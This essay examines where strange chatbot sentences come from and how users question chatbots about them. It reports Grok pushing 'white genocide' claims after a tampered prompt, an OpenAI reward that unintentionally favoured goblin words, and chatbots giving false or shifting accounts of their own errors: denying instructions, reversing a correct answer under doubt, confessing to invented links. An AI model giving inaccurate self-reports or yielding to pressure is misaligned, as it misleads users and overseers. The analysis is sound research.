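A generated sentence is strange when it departs from what its reader expected, so the same sentence can be strange to one person and ordinary to another. The bread sentence surprises someone who puts all their food in the refrigerator, but not a baker.

Readers expect a reply to fit the question, so a word that doesn't fit can seem strange even when they could have predicted it. In March 2026 some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, complained that the word "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. By then they could have predicted the word, but it was still out of place in an answer about spreadsheets.

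A false sentence may not look strange. In *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the software company Opper published several models' votes on that question. GPT-5 answered that there is one, "supported across major platforms". There has never been a seahorse emoji, but many people remember seeing one, and to them the answer looks normal. A user who asks "Why?" only when something looks odd will accept this false answer, even though they will question the true sentence about bread.

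Strangeness is also separate from offensiveness. A user who asked for a villain's lines in a play would not be surprised by an insult, and a mention of a goblin in an answer about spreadsheets is strange but inoffensive. Some replies are both. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, responded to a question about baseball with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The remarks would have been just as offensive, but less strange, in a conversation about South African politics.

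A reader can find a sentence strange even when it was probable under the model, because the model's probabilities are different from the reader's expectations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), for example, explains that a model mentioned goblins more often because training had made the word more probable. Improbable sentences, meanwhile, are usually unremarkable, because a sentence's probability falls as it gets longer. If each token in a twenty-token sentence has a probability of one half, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million, so a developer who searched the logs for improbable sentences would mostly find long ones.

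### Four places to look

A chatbot's reply depends on the context (the text the model receives), the learned weights, the random draws made in sampling, and the serving software and chips that run the model for its users. If an engineer repeated all of these exactly, the model would produce the same reply. The cause of a strange sentence can therefore lie in any of them.

The cause lies in one of these places if changing only that place would have removed the strangeness or made it much rarer. Sometimes changing either of two places would be enough. For example, a goblin may appear only when a playful system prompt is combined with a model's learned tendency to mention goblins. The operator could then remove the goblin by rewriting the prompt, or the developer could do so by retraining the model.

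### An instruction the user cannot see

Grok answers questions in public on the social network X. For a few hours on Wednesday 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide", whatever people had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a request for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a baseball player for the Baltimore Orioles.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that whoever made it had got around its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and that it had reversed the change.

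The pattern fits that explanation. Random draws would not produce the same topic in reply after reply to unrelated questions, and weights normally stay the same until a company installs a newly trained model. A new instruction can affect any conversation as soon as someone adds it, and its effect can end just as suddenly. But xAI described the instruction without quoting it, so people outside the company have to rely on that description and can't check how closely the replies followed the instruction.

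Users also asked Grok itself. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, it wrote to one of them that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. According to eWeek, when CNBC asked, it replied that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. The reply AFP reported is closer to xAI's statement, but someone who had received only the denial could not have known that.

xAI promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an incident in February on an unauthorised change. Publication lets outsiders read the instructions, but they still can't confirm that the running chatbot uses them. Someone who bypassed the review could presumably alter the live prompt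 and leave the published copy as it was.

An instruction can also bring out something already in the weights. Two months later Grok was producing toxic replies again, and xAI removed a directive from its prompt. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, pointed out that language models first train on unfiltered text from the internet. He said the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. If he is right, the cause lay partly in the context and partly in the weights. Removing the directive was a quick repair, but it didn't change the weights.

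### An emoji that does not exist

The seahorse emoji became a popular joke in 2025 because of how ChatGPT answered questions about it. *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, an article on the German technology news site heise, describes a long reply that alternates between yes and no, with strings of horses, unicorns and sea creatures in between. ChatGPT eventually reached the right answer and suggested combining two existing emojis.

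The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation, which starts with the network's final layer. This layer produces a list of numbers for the next token. The network compares this list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding up the products, which gives the token's logit. To write "hello", the network needs a final list that resembles the stored list for "hello". For a seahorse emoji, it produces a list that is something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no token has a stored list that matches.

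A simplified version needs only three numbers, for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji". Suppose the final layer produces (1, 1, 2).

| Token | Stored numbers | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if there were one | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |

The best match is missing from the vocabulary, so at a temperature of 1 the fish and the horse each get a probability of 42 per cent and the word gets 16 per cent. After the promise of a seahorse and a picture of a horse, a correction and another attempt are both likely continuations.

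This explains the wrong picture but not the "yes" before it. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes the independent researcher Theia Vogel, who suggests two possible reasons for the "yes". Models may have learned the belief that a seahorse emoji exists from the many people who hold it, or models and people may both generalise from the other sea animals in Unicode, the standard that defines emojis. Someone did propose a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018. If models copied the belief, developers could filter it out of the training text, but it might come back anyway if models generalise.

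When heise asked Gemini and Meta AI, they correctly answered that there is no such emoji. Gemini also mentioned the discussions on TikTok and Reddit, which its software may have looked up and put in the context. If so, the difference between the chatbots is weak evidence that some have better weights on this point.

Some oddities in a model's weights are visible without running it. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) examined the stored table of numbers that produces the logits in each of three models with public weights. Miyashita used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the main directions in each table. For each direction, Miyashita listed the tokens whose logits rise most when the network's final numbers point in that direction. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the list whose tokens most resembled each other consisted of English words with the long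 s, a form of s that printers stopped using around 1800.

A related score picked out a glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. A glitch token triggers odd behaviour, typically because it rarely appeared in training. This one is a Chinese phrase about an encyclopedia of plants, and users had already reported it. Miyashita also compared a small Qwen model before and after post-training. Some of its word lists were too offensive to print, and these appeared in both versions, so they must have come from pre-training.

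None of this shows how often a user would see such words, because a direction in the table matters only if the network's final numbers point that way. In ordinary conversation, they may never point towards eighteenth-century spelling.

### A bad draw

Sampling can produce a strange sentence when nothing is wrong with the prompt, the weights or the software. If each token has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of being odd, a reply of $n$ tokens contains at least one odd token with probability

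$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With a chance of 1 in 1,000 and 500 tokens, that is 39 per cent.

| Chance that a token is odd | Reply of 40 tokens | Reply of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 99% |

The formula only assumes that each token has this chance as long as no earlier token was odd. What happens after the first odd token doesn't affect the 39 per cent, but it does affect how strange the reply becomes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation for it. ChatGPT could identify 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87 per cent. So most of the falsehoods arose because the models continued in a way that fitted a wrong answer they had already given, not because they lacked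 knowledge. Both models are old now, but an unlucky early draw can still steer the rest of a reply.

Companies limit the risk of drawing an odd token with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a report on faults in the company's chatbot Claude, gives the usual threshold for their total probability as 0.99 or 0.999. If an odd token has a probability of 0.001 and the tokens ranked above it add up to 0.9985, a threshold of 0.99 excludes it but a threshold of 0.999 does not.

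When a strange sentence comes from an unlucky random draw, the company has nothing to repair, so the public examples are informal. In one run of Opper's poll *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the model Kimi K2.5 said the emoji doesn't exist. In another run, it said the emoji does exist and named the Unicode version that had supposedly introduced it. The simplest explanation is that both answers had a fair probability and the random draw determined which one appeared, but the provider may have changed something between the two runs.

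Chance is an unsatisfying explanation, but if a token really had a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is no further reason why it came up on a particular occasion. For a more likely token, chance is only part of the explanation. In the bread example, "freezer" had a probability of one in eight at the highest temperature, so explaining why it came up also requires explaining why it was so probable.

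### Software that gets the numbers wrong

On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began writing gibberish. One reply, quoted in Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024), asked whether it would "glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". OpenAI's engineers identified the fault within minutes of announcing that they were investigating. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) later explained that an optimisation had introduced a bug, and "inference kernels produced incorrect results" on certain configurations of graphics chips. An inference kernel is a small program that does part of the model's arithmetic on the chip.

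Not everyone who read this explanation could use it. *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the software had chosen the wrong tokens and requested the sentence about kernels in layman's terms. One commenter guessed that these kernels were like the core of an operating system, which is a different meaning of the word. OpenAI's wording is also ambiguous. The company placed the bug in the step where the model "chooses these numbers", which could mean that the probabilities were wrong or that tokens were drawn from them incorrectly.

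Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three bugs had affected Claude in August and early September, and that two of them changed which tokens came out. The company introduced one of these two on 25 August when it misconfigured its servers. Tokens that should have been very rare sometimes got a high probability, so a few users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply. The model's weights had not changed, but anyone who looked only at the probabilities the servers calculated would have concluded that the model favoured Thai.

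The other bug could remove the most probable token from the draw. The network calculated its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the chips sometimes converted them to more precise 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format, 0.4010 and 0.4005 round to the same value, so two tokens could be tied in one part of the program but not in another. When different parts ranked different tokens first, the most probable token could drop out. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse fault in a shortcut for finding the top tokens.

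In the bread example, at a temperature of 1, losing the top token, "refrigerator", raises the chance of "open" from 26 to 88 per cent and that of "freezer" from 3.5 to 12 per cent. The false sentence about freezers becomes more than three times as likely, and it still reads fluently.

Anthropic's usual tests missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The shortcut's behaviour also depended on irrelevant things, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which looks to a user like an unlucky random choice of words.

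### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's investigation into ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" is unusually well documented, and it shows how a cause can begin in one place and end up in another. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. It does not report how common the words were before then. The company wasn't especially worried at the time.

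The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysts looked at where the goblins were. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was called Nerdy. It accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". To compare Nerdy with everything else, we divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

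Per response, Nerdy produced about 78 times as many goblins as the rest of ChatGPT.

An obvious possible cause was the system prompt for Nerdy, which called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. But the parts that OpenAI has published don't mention goblins, and OpenAI thinks the prompt only partly explains the habit. The word had also become more common from one model to the next, which suggested that training contributed.

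One of the rewards OpenAI used in post-training was for replies that suited the Nerdy personality. The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the replies with these words, which nobody had intended. We would expect around 50 per cent if the words had no effect on the scores. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the score differences, so it is hard to judge how large the effect was.

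This explained the goblins in Nerdy replies, but other users were getting them too. So the team tracked the words through training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rates rose by nearly the same proportion in both, so the words could become more common everywhere and still be concentrated in Nerdy replies. For instance, if Nerdy samples went from 10 goblins per thousand to 20, the others might have gone from 0.13 to 0.26.

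OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's replies, and reusing some of those replies in later training made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

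In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and OpenAI's employees noticed that it often mentioned goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex. The company added an instruction to the Codex prompt to reduce these mentions.

Two of these events work as rough experiments. After the Nerdy setting disappeared, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Its weights had presumably not changed, so the prompt had been contributing. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without one, so by then the habit was in the weights.

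The link between the reward and the wider spread is less certain. Two rates that rise together may have a common cause, such as another reward that also favoured whimsical language. Retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward and counting its mentions of goblins would test the link directly, but this would be expensive, and OpenAI reports no such run. The company writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

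### A habit and a single sentence

Suppose that after the launch of GPT-5.1, a user asked about bread and read, "Think of the cold as a little goblin that hardens the crumb." The investigation explains why such sentences became common, but not why this one appeared.

Doctors have the same difficulty with a smoker who develops lung cancer. Smoking multiplies the risk, but some people who have never smoked also get the disease, and nothing in an individual case may show whether smoking caused it. We can at least estimate the odds for the goblins. If the word became 2.75 times as common after the launch, then of every 275 mentions, about 100 would have occurred at the old rate and 175 are extra. A given mention therefore had roughly a 64 per cent chance of being extra, assuming that the change at the launch never prevented a mention. With the Nerdy setting on, nearly all mentions were extra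 compared with other replies.

Even if this point were certain, the user might still want to know why the goblin appeared in a sentence about cold air and not in the next one, or why it was a goblin and not a thief. These questions are about one context and one series of draws. Answering them would require the probabilities at the words "a little", and OpenAI's post gives no such figures for any reply.

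The investigation also depended on data that users don't have. OpenAI counted words across all of ChatGPT's traffic and sorted the counts by personality. It had the reward scores from training and could search the training examples. A user has only their own conversations. Suppose "goblin" used to occur once in a thousand replies. After a rise of 175 per cent, someone who read a thousand replies would expect to see it two or three times. But even at the old rate, they would have about an 8 per cent chance of seeing it three or more times, so seeing it three times is weak evidence of a change.

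### Telling the causes apart

Several tests can narrow down where a cause lies, but not everyone can run them.

| Test | What it helps to separate | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same message many times | A rare draw from a stable tendency | Any user, roughly |
| Change the prompt | Context from weights | Users for their own messages, operators for the system prompt |
| Compare frequencies across users, dates and settings | A widespread habit from a coincidence | The company |
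| Run the same weights on other software or chips | Serving software from everything else | The company, or anyone if the weights are public |

Resampling is the easiest test. If a user asks the question about bread twenty more times, each in a new conversation, and the oddity never returns, it probably occurs in fewer than 14 per cent of replies. At a higher rate, twenty normal replies in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. But a software bug can look like either chance or a fault in the weights. The bug that removed Claude's top token came and went between identical requests, as a chance error would. Another bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, and a user's later requests then tended to go to the same wrong server, so repeated tries would have looked consistently bad, as if the weights were at fault.

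Changing the prompt is also easy to do badly. GPT-5 answered that a seahorse emoji exists in one poll and that it doesn't in Opper's *Is there a sea horse emoji?*, where the prompt also included an instruction to output the emoji. The difference may have come from the new wording or from random sampling. One answer to each version isn't enough to tell which, but twenty answers to each would give a fair idea.

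Users can reword their own messages, but they normally can't remove a line from the system prompt. Codex is an exception, because OpenAI has published a command that starts it without the instructions about goblins. Anyone who uses Codex with GPT-5.5 can give it the same tasks with and without those instructions and count how often it mentions creatures. Only xAI could have compared Grok's replies with and without the altered instruction while it was in force.

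Only the company can compare frequencies across all its users, and even it may not be able to read the conversations freely. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read them, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback, and this slowed the investigation. Public complaints were little help at first, because the bugs affected platforms at different rates and the reports contradicted one another. But specific reports of what had changed, with examples, eventually helped the engineers isolate the faults.

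Engineers check the serving software by running the same calculation on a different system. Anthropic's faulty shortcut for finding the top tokens gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on the specialised chips, which showed that the fault was in the software for those chips. Someone who runs an open model at home can make the same kind of comparison, but a user of Claude or ChatGPT can only report the strange sentence and wait for the company to investigate.

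## Why a strange sentence leads people to ask for reasons

A user who reads a strange sentence can ask the chatbot about it instead of reporting it to the company, although it is odd to question a machine. Psychologists have studied when people want an explanation, and researchers who study conversation have examined why people expect the speaker to give one.

### Surprise and the wish for an explanation

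Psychologists have long argued that people look for causes mainly when something departs from the normal course of events. People rarely ask why a train arrived on time, for example. Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski set out a version of this idea in 1986, and a 2019 review by Tim Miller brought it to researchers who work on explaining AI. What counts as normal also affects which answer will satisfy us. A house fire needs oxygen, but a house always contains oxygen, so we want to hear about the faulty heater that started the fire.

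Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested the link between surprise and wanting an explanation. Their 33 participants, all from academic institutions, read short descriptions of a household robot that did something unexpected in a kitchen. In the paper's main example, a user asks the robot to move used cups from a table to the dishwasher. The robot is near the table, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Participants rated their surprise from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) and said whether they would like the robot to explain its action. Each participant responded to at least three of six scenarios, which gave 120 answers.

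Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If the ratings went into the regression as the numbers 1 to 5, the odds at a surprise rating of $s$ are

$$0.22 \times 3.30^{s}$$

and we can turn them back into chances.

| Surprise rating | Estimated chance of wanting an explanation |
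|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 5 | 99% |

Most of the increase occurs at low levels of surprise, because nearly everyone who was at least moderately surprised wanted an explanation. The estimate for people who were not surprised at all is rough, but 42 per cent is high. Saying yes in a questionnaire takes little effort, whereas a chatbot user has to type a question and read the answer. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, some of whom may want explanations for everything, so the interval is probably too narrow.

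Participants also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation, again from 1 to 5. Explanations that named the circumstances behind the robot's action averaged 4.38, while those that gave only its overall goal averaged 1.59. This fits the example of the fire. Participants already knew the goal and wanted to know what was special about the situation.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham et al., 2025) argues that people who generally trust a household robot ask it for an explanation because its behaviour differed from what they expected. In the paper's example, a robot puts a birthday cake outside on the patio. Its owner knows that the cake has to stay cool but not that it is too big for the fridge, and a good explanation supplies that missing belief. In support, the paper cites a survey which found that non-experts' need for an explanation of a particular output most often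 arises from surprise. But the survey questioned people who work on AI products, so it is evidence of what those people think users want.

The bread sentence fits this model well because the user believes that cold keeps food fresh but doesn't know what it does to starch. In this model, though, the robot reasons from stored facts and rules, so the fact that resolves its owner's surprise is also one that the robot used. With a language model, the fact that resolves the user's surprise may not be one that the language model used.

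Other strange sentences don't involve a disagreement. When Thai characters appeared in Claude's English replies, no missing fact would have made them appropriate.

Wang and colleagues used written scenes, and Spillner and colleagues proposed a design. Neither study involved a chatbot. Surprise probably works in a similar way when people read a chatbot's reply, but these studies don't show how often a surprised reader would ask for reasons.

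### Why people ask the speaker

Surprise alone doesn't explain why someone would ask the chatbot itself about a strange sentence. If a washing machine stops halfway through a cycle, its owner may badly want an explanation, but will probably look in the manual.

Conversation analysis, the study of how people take turns in talk and deal with misunderstandings, offers an explanation. Speakers assume that people have reasons for what they say and can give them if asked. Conversation analysts call a reason given this way an account. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel counted this assumption among what he called trust conditions. Erdal (2025) describes the others in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands. We also assume that the other person is competent and sincere, that we share a world we can both refer to, and that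 the other person will help clear up any trouble. People normally keep these assumptions until repeated attempts to clear something up have failed.

In one experiment, Garfinkel told participants that they were trying out a new kind of psychotherapy. They asked a supposed therapist yes-or-no questions about personal matters, and reflected aloud on each answer before asking the next question. The answers were random, but participants treated them as replies to their questions and often reported that they understood what the therapist had meant.

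The experiment shows that one person can supply all the meaning in a conversation. However, the participants thought a person was answering them, while chatbot users usually know they are talking to a machine.

Asking someone for an account also implies criticism. In *Soliciting accounts with why-interrogatives in conversation*, Bolden and Robinson (2011) argue that a question such as "Why did you do that?" treats the other person as knowing something the questioner doesn't, but also conveys that what they did goes against common sense and was unwarranted. This is why such questions often occur in complaints and accusations. If a friend told us that bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator, "Why did you say that?" would sound like a challenge, even if we only wanted to learn about bread.

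Because of this implied criticism, people tend to avoid asking for reasons directly, and often give the other person a chance to offer them. Chatbot users have less reason to be careful because they have no friendship to damage. People might therefore ask chatbots for reasons more often than they ask each other, although the studies here don't compare the two.

The criticism in a why-question also helps explain why people might ask about something that should no longer surprise them. Wang and colleagues' robot software keeps a list of the actions a user expects to follow each action. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so it explains each new sequence only once. By the same logic, ChatGPT's users should have stopped wondering about goblins after the first few. Instead, some complained that the word kept appearing, and a why-question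 can express such a complaint.

### Twenty-four conversations about errors

Erdal searched WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, for ones in which users confronted the chatbot about a mistake. The Allen Institute for AI gathered the collection between April 2023 and April 2024 by offering free access on the website Hugging Face to people who agreed to share their chats. About three quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5-turbo and the rest used GPT-4. Both models are now obsolete, and the interface had no web search.

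For the study, Erdal needed conversations in which a user objected to an error and then objected again after the chatbot's response. Filters for length, English, computer code and offensive content reduced the collection to 97,729 conversations. Erdal then searched for user messages that began with words such as "no" or "actually", or contained words such as "wrong" in the first sentence. This search found four suitable conversations, and browsing found a fifth. The chatbot's responses in these five tended to begin with an apology, so Erdal then searched for two apologies in a row and found nineteen more conversations.

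The resulting 24 conversations can show how people confront a chatbot, but not how often they do. The searches missed anyone who objected in different words and didn't get two apologies, and the study excluded anyone who objected once and gave up. The sample also can't be used to estimate how often chatbots apologise, because Erdal found most of the conversations by searching for apologies.

The thesis analyses six of the conversations closely and identifies four practices.

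| Practice | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterinforming | Contradicts the chatbot from the user's own knowledge | "that is incorrect", about a court case |
| Known-answer request | Asks for something the user already knows, as a test | Asking for a hymn's lyrics after several wrong statements about the hymn |
| Ascriptive B-event question | Suggests a cause for the error and asks the chatbot to confirm it | "Are these fake websites you made?" |
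| Direct complaint | Blames the chatbot | "I have to find it myself" |

The third name comes from a distinction between what one speaker, A, knows and what the other, B, knows. B is normally the one who can say why B said something. A user who asks whether the chatbot made up some websites is guessing at a fact of this kind and treating the chatbot as the authority on it.

Users can contradict a chatbot in different ways. One user quoted a hymn, and the chatbot gave it the wrong title. The user replied "thats not the right song" and then "thats wrong" without giving the right title, as a teacher might do with a pupil who ought to know it. After a third wrong title, the user gave the right one in capital letters, and the chatbot rejected it.

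Another user was more practical and never asked why the chatbot's paragraphs were wrong. This person wanted a paragraph about Nancy B., a patient in Quebec who won the right to have her respirator disconnected. After two false versions, the user left without replying and started a new conversation 29 seconds later. When more errors followed, the user pasted in 175 words of correct information, which the chatbot paraphrased.

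### The asteroid Perdix

One of the six conversations contains the question "why did you say" and a long dispute about the answer. The user began by asking a preview version of GPT-4 to describe the asteroid Perdix. The reply was nearly 300 words long, and its first sentence gave the asteroid's number as 11195.

The user wrote, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Phrasing the correction as a question was polite and gave the chatbot a chance to explain the mistake. The chatbot apologised, agreed that the number was 8758, and added more facts about the asteroid, but gave no reason for the error.

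The user then asked directly for an explanation and suggested a possible one: "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" People who work with language models use "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. The chatbot replied that this was an error in the information provided, not a hallucination.

That did not satisfy the user, who replied, "i think you may have hallucinated". The chatbot responded to the literal meaning of the word, writing that as an AI it had no sensations or states like a human's and therefore couldn't hallucinate. It attributed the mistake to an error in processing the information.

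The user pointed out that hallucination was a widely known phenomenon in AI. This time the chatbot described the word as a metaphor for incorrect or nonsensical output, a definition that fitted the wrong number exactly. But it still called the number an error rather than a hallucination in the human sense.

The user then tried asking where the chatbot had found the incorrect information. The chatbot replied that the information hadn't come from any specific source and referred to its training data. It also suggested that it might have conflated two pieces of information. The user gave up on finding the cause and asked for a brief overview of "Perdix (8758)". The chatbot gave one, and the conversation ended there.

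The user spent four messages on why the number was wrong. They first asked for an explanation only after the chatbot had admitted the mistake without giving one. By then they already had the right number, so a correction was evidently not enough for them.

Erdal sees two attitudes in these messages. The user regards the chatbot as a tool with a known fault, but also asks it to explain the fault and argues politely with its explanation. Erdal proposes the word "socioinstrument" for something people treat in both ways at once. Another user showed both attitudes in a single message. After three broken links to a laptop maker's website, this user complained that they had expected "a robot" to make life easier, and ended the sentence with "mister".

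### Performative accountability

The chatbot's answers helped keep the argument about Perdix going because each was a plausible reply that the user could question in turn. If a user treats an error as something the chatbot should answer for, the chatbot responds as an accountable person would, such as with an apology, a reason or a confession. Erdal calls this performative accountability.

In the conversation about Nancy B., the user wrote "that is incorrect", and the chatbot apologised and agreed with the correction, then gave another false version of the case. Later, a mostly correct paragraph again included a false detail about the family. This time the user just asked for a new version without the family, and the chatbot supplied one without apologising. The errors were similar, but the user presented only the first as a fault. The user's wording may therefore bring out the apology, though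 this is a comparison of two messages, not a controlled experiment.

Erdal builds on an experiment in which Pütz and Esposito asked a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number. It is, but the chatbot said no. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologised, said that it had misspoken, and called the number prime. When they asked again, it went back to its first answer, writing that "upon further examination" 9791 was not prime. The chatbot changed its answer when the questions implied doubt, whether or not the previous answer was right.

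In the conversation about fake websites, the user wanted to get around the restrictions on an iPad, but the chatbot gave them a series of links that didn't work. When the user asked whether the websites were fakes it had made, the chatbot answered, "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading them. The user told it off and left. After this accusation and confession, the broken links looked like deliberate deception rather than failed attempts to help.

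At least some of those links have a less dramatic explanation. The user had opened the conversation with a long prompt meant to disable the chatbot's safeguards, and the prompt told the chatbot to make up answers when it didn't know them. If the chatbot followed that instruction, it would have invented links without any plan to deceive. But the user with the laptop also got false links without giving such an instruction, so the chatbot might have invented the links anyway.

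ELIZA could not have kept up this kind of exchange for long. Garfinkel experimented with ELIZA and similar programs, and was interested in what happened when a user tried to clear up some trouble. The scripted replies soon stopped making sense, and the user could see that the program was incompetent. A modern chatbot can answer a complaint as fluently as any other message, so complaining may strengthen the impression that someone competent is there. Erdal goes further and regards a chatbot's explanations of itself as inevitably misleading. Whether they can be true is a separate question that these transcripts can't settle.

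### How many people ask

Users ask why less often than one might expect, even in a sample chosen for confrontation. In the six conversations, as Erdal presents them, only the Perdix user asks why the chatbot said something. The others correct it, test it, accuse it, complain or leave. One asks the chatbot for the full text of an ancient Greek passage that the user has already looked up, gets a false version, and ends the conversation without comment.

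Logs from students show similar behaviour. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates who donated their full chat histories, covering December 2022 to January 2024. Students who got a bad answer often told ChatGPT to fix it or rephrased the question. One wrote, "You're wrong, fix it immediately." Another told ChatGPT to "say the correct answer and why", but wanted a justification for the correct answer, not an explanation of the wrong one.

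An apology and a correction may be enough for many people. In the students' logs, apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of heavier use the following week, ahead of any kind of task. When students had to revise their prompts a lot, they used ChatGPT less the next week. In one example, the reply contained an apology for a wrong average and the correct figure, but no explanation of the mistake. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students find it rewarding when the chatbot repairs a conversation that has gone wrong.

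The result may have another cause. ChatGPT usually apologises when a student has stayed to complain, so some of the students who received apologies may already have been persistent, or had a lot of coursework at the time. These explanations are hard to separate with 36 students from one university.

People treat robots in much the same way. Erdal describes a study in which a robot called Pepper gave older people a spoken health survey. Communication broke down more than 300 times in 36 interviews, most often because Pepper misheard an answer or didn't respond. Participants usually repeated their answers and sometimes rephrased them. Pepper first didn't respond to one participant's "ten" and then registered it as "naught", so the participant settled for "nine".

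Public complaints about chatbots rarely mention a lack of explanations. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025. They used a language model to sort the problems described into seven categories. Problems with explaining or interpreting the chatbot made up 1.23 per cent, while errors and unreliable performance averaged 61.3 per cent across the chatbots.

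This is a serious objection to the idea that opacity troubles most users, but the figure of 1.23 per cent is less exact than it looks. Li and colleagues checked the language model's sorting of 200 entries against human judgements and found that it was right 87 per cent of the time. At a rate of 1.23 per cent, we would expect only two or three of those entries to be about explanations, too few to show how well the model recognised them. Mistakes in sorting the large categories can also easily distort the count for a small one.

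Another category, accountability and transparency, averaged 16.1 per cent. It covers how much information users can get about a system, so some complaints about opacity may have been counted there.

More importantly, someone who asks a chatbot "Why?" and gets a convincing answer has nothing to complain about on Reddit, so the posts are weak evidence of how often people ask chatbots for reasons. They do show that when people describe their problems with chatbots in public, they mostly write about wrong or unreliable answers.

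Some of the posts suggest that people may not want an explanation even when they can have one. One person guessed that the average user would prefer a summary to the full reasoning. Another thought of ChatGPT as a formless, spider-like intelligence and preferred not to know what it was really like. Li and colleagues found that the need for an explanation often became important only when a lot was at stake and people had to check an answer. The kitchen survey could not have shown this difference, because an unexpected move by a robot putting away cups never has serious consequences.

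### Belief or habit

People who ask a chatbot for its reasons may believe that it has some, or they may be following a habit from talking with other people. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, leaned towards the first view. He was surprised that even people who knew how the program worked responded to it as if it understood them, and he called this "powerful delusional thinking". Garfinkel thought they were just making sense of whatever the other side said, as people do in any conversation.

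Research on other machines supports Garfinkel to some extent. Ammari and colleagues cite a long series of studies that found people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. People can thank a chatbot without believing that it enjoys being thanked. The user who worked on the Nancy B. paragraphs treated the chatbot as a faulty tool for most of the conversation, then thanked it when it finally produced a good paragraph.

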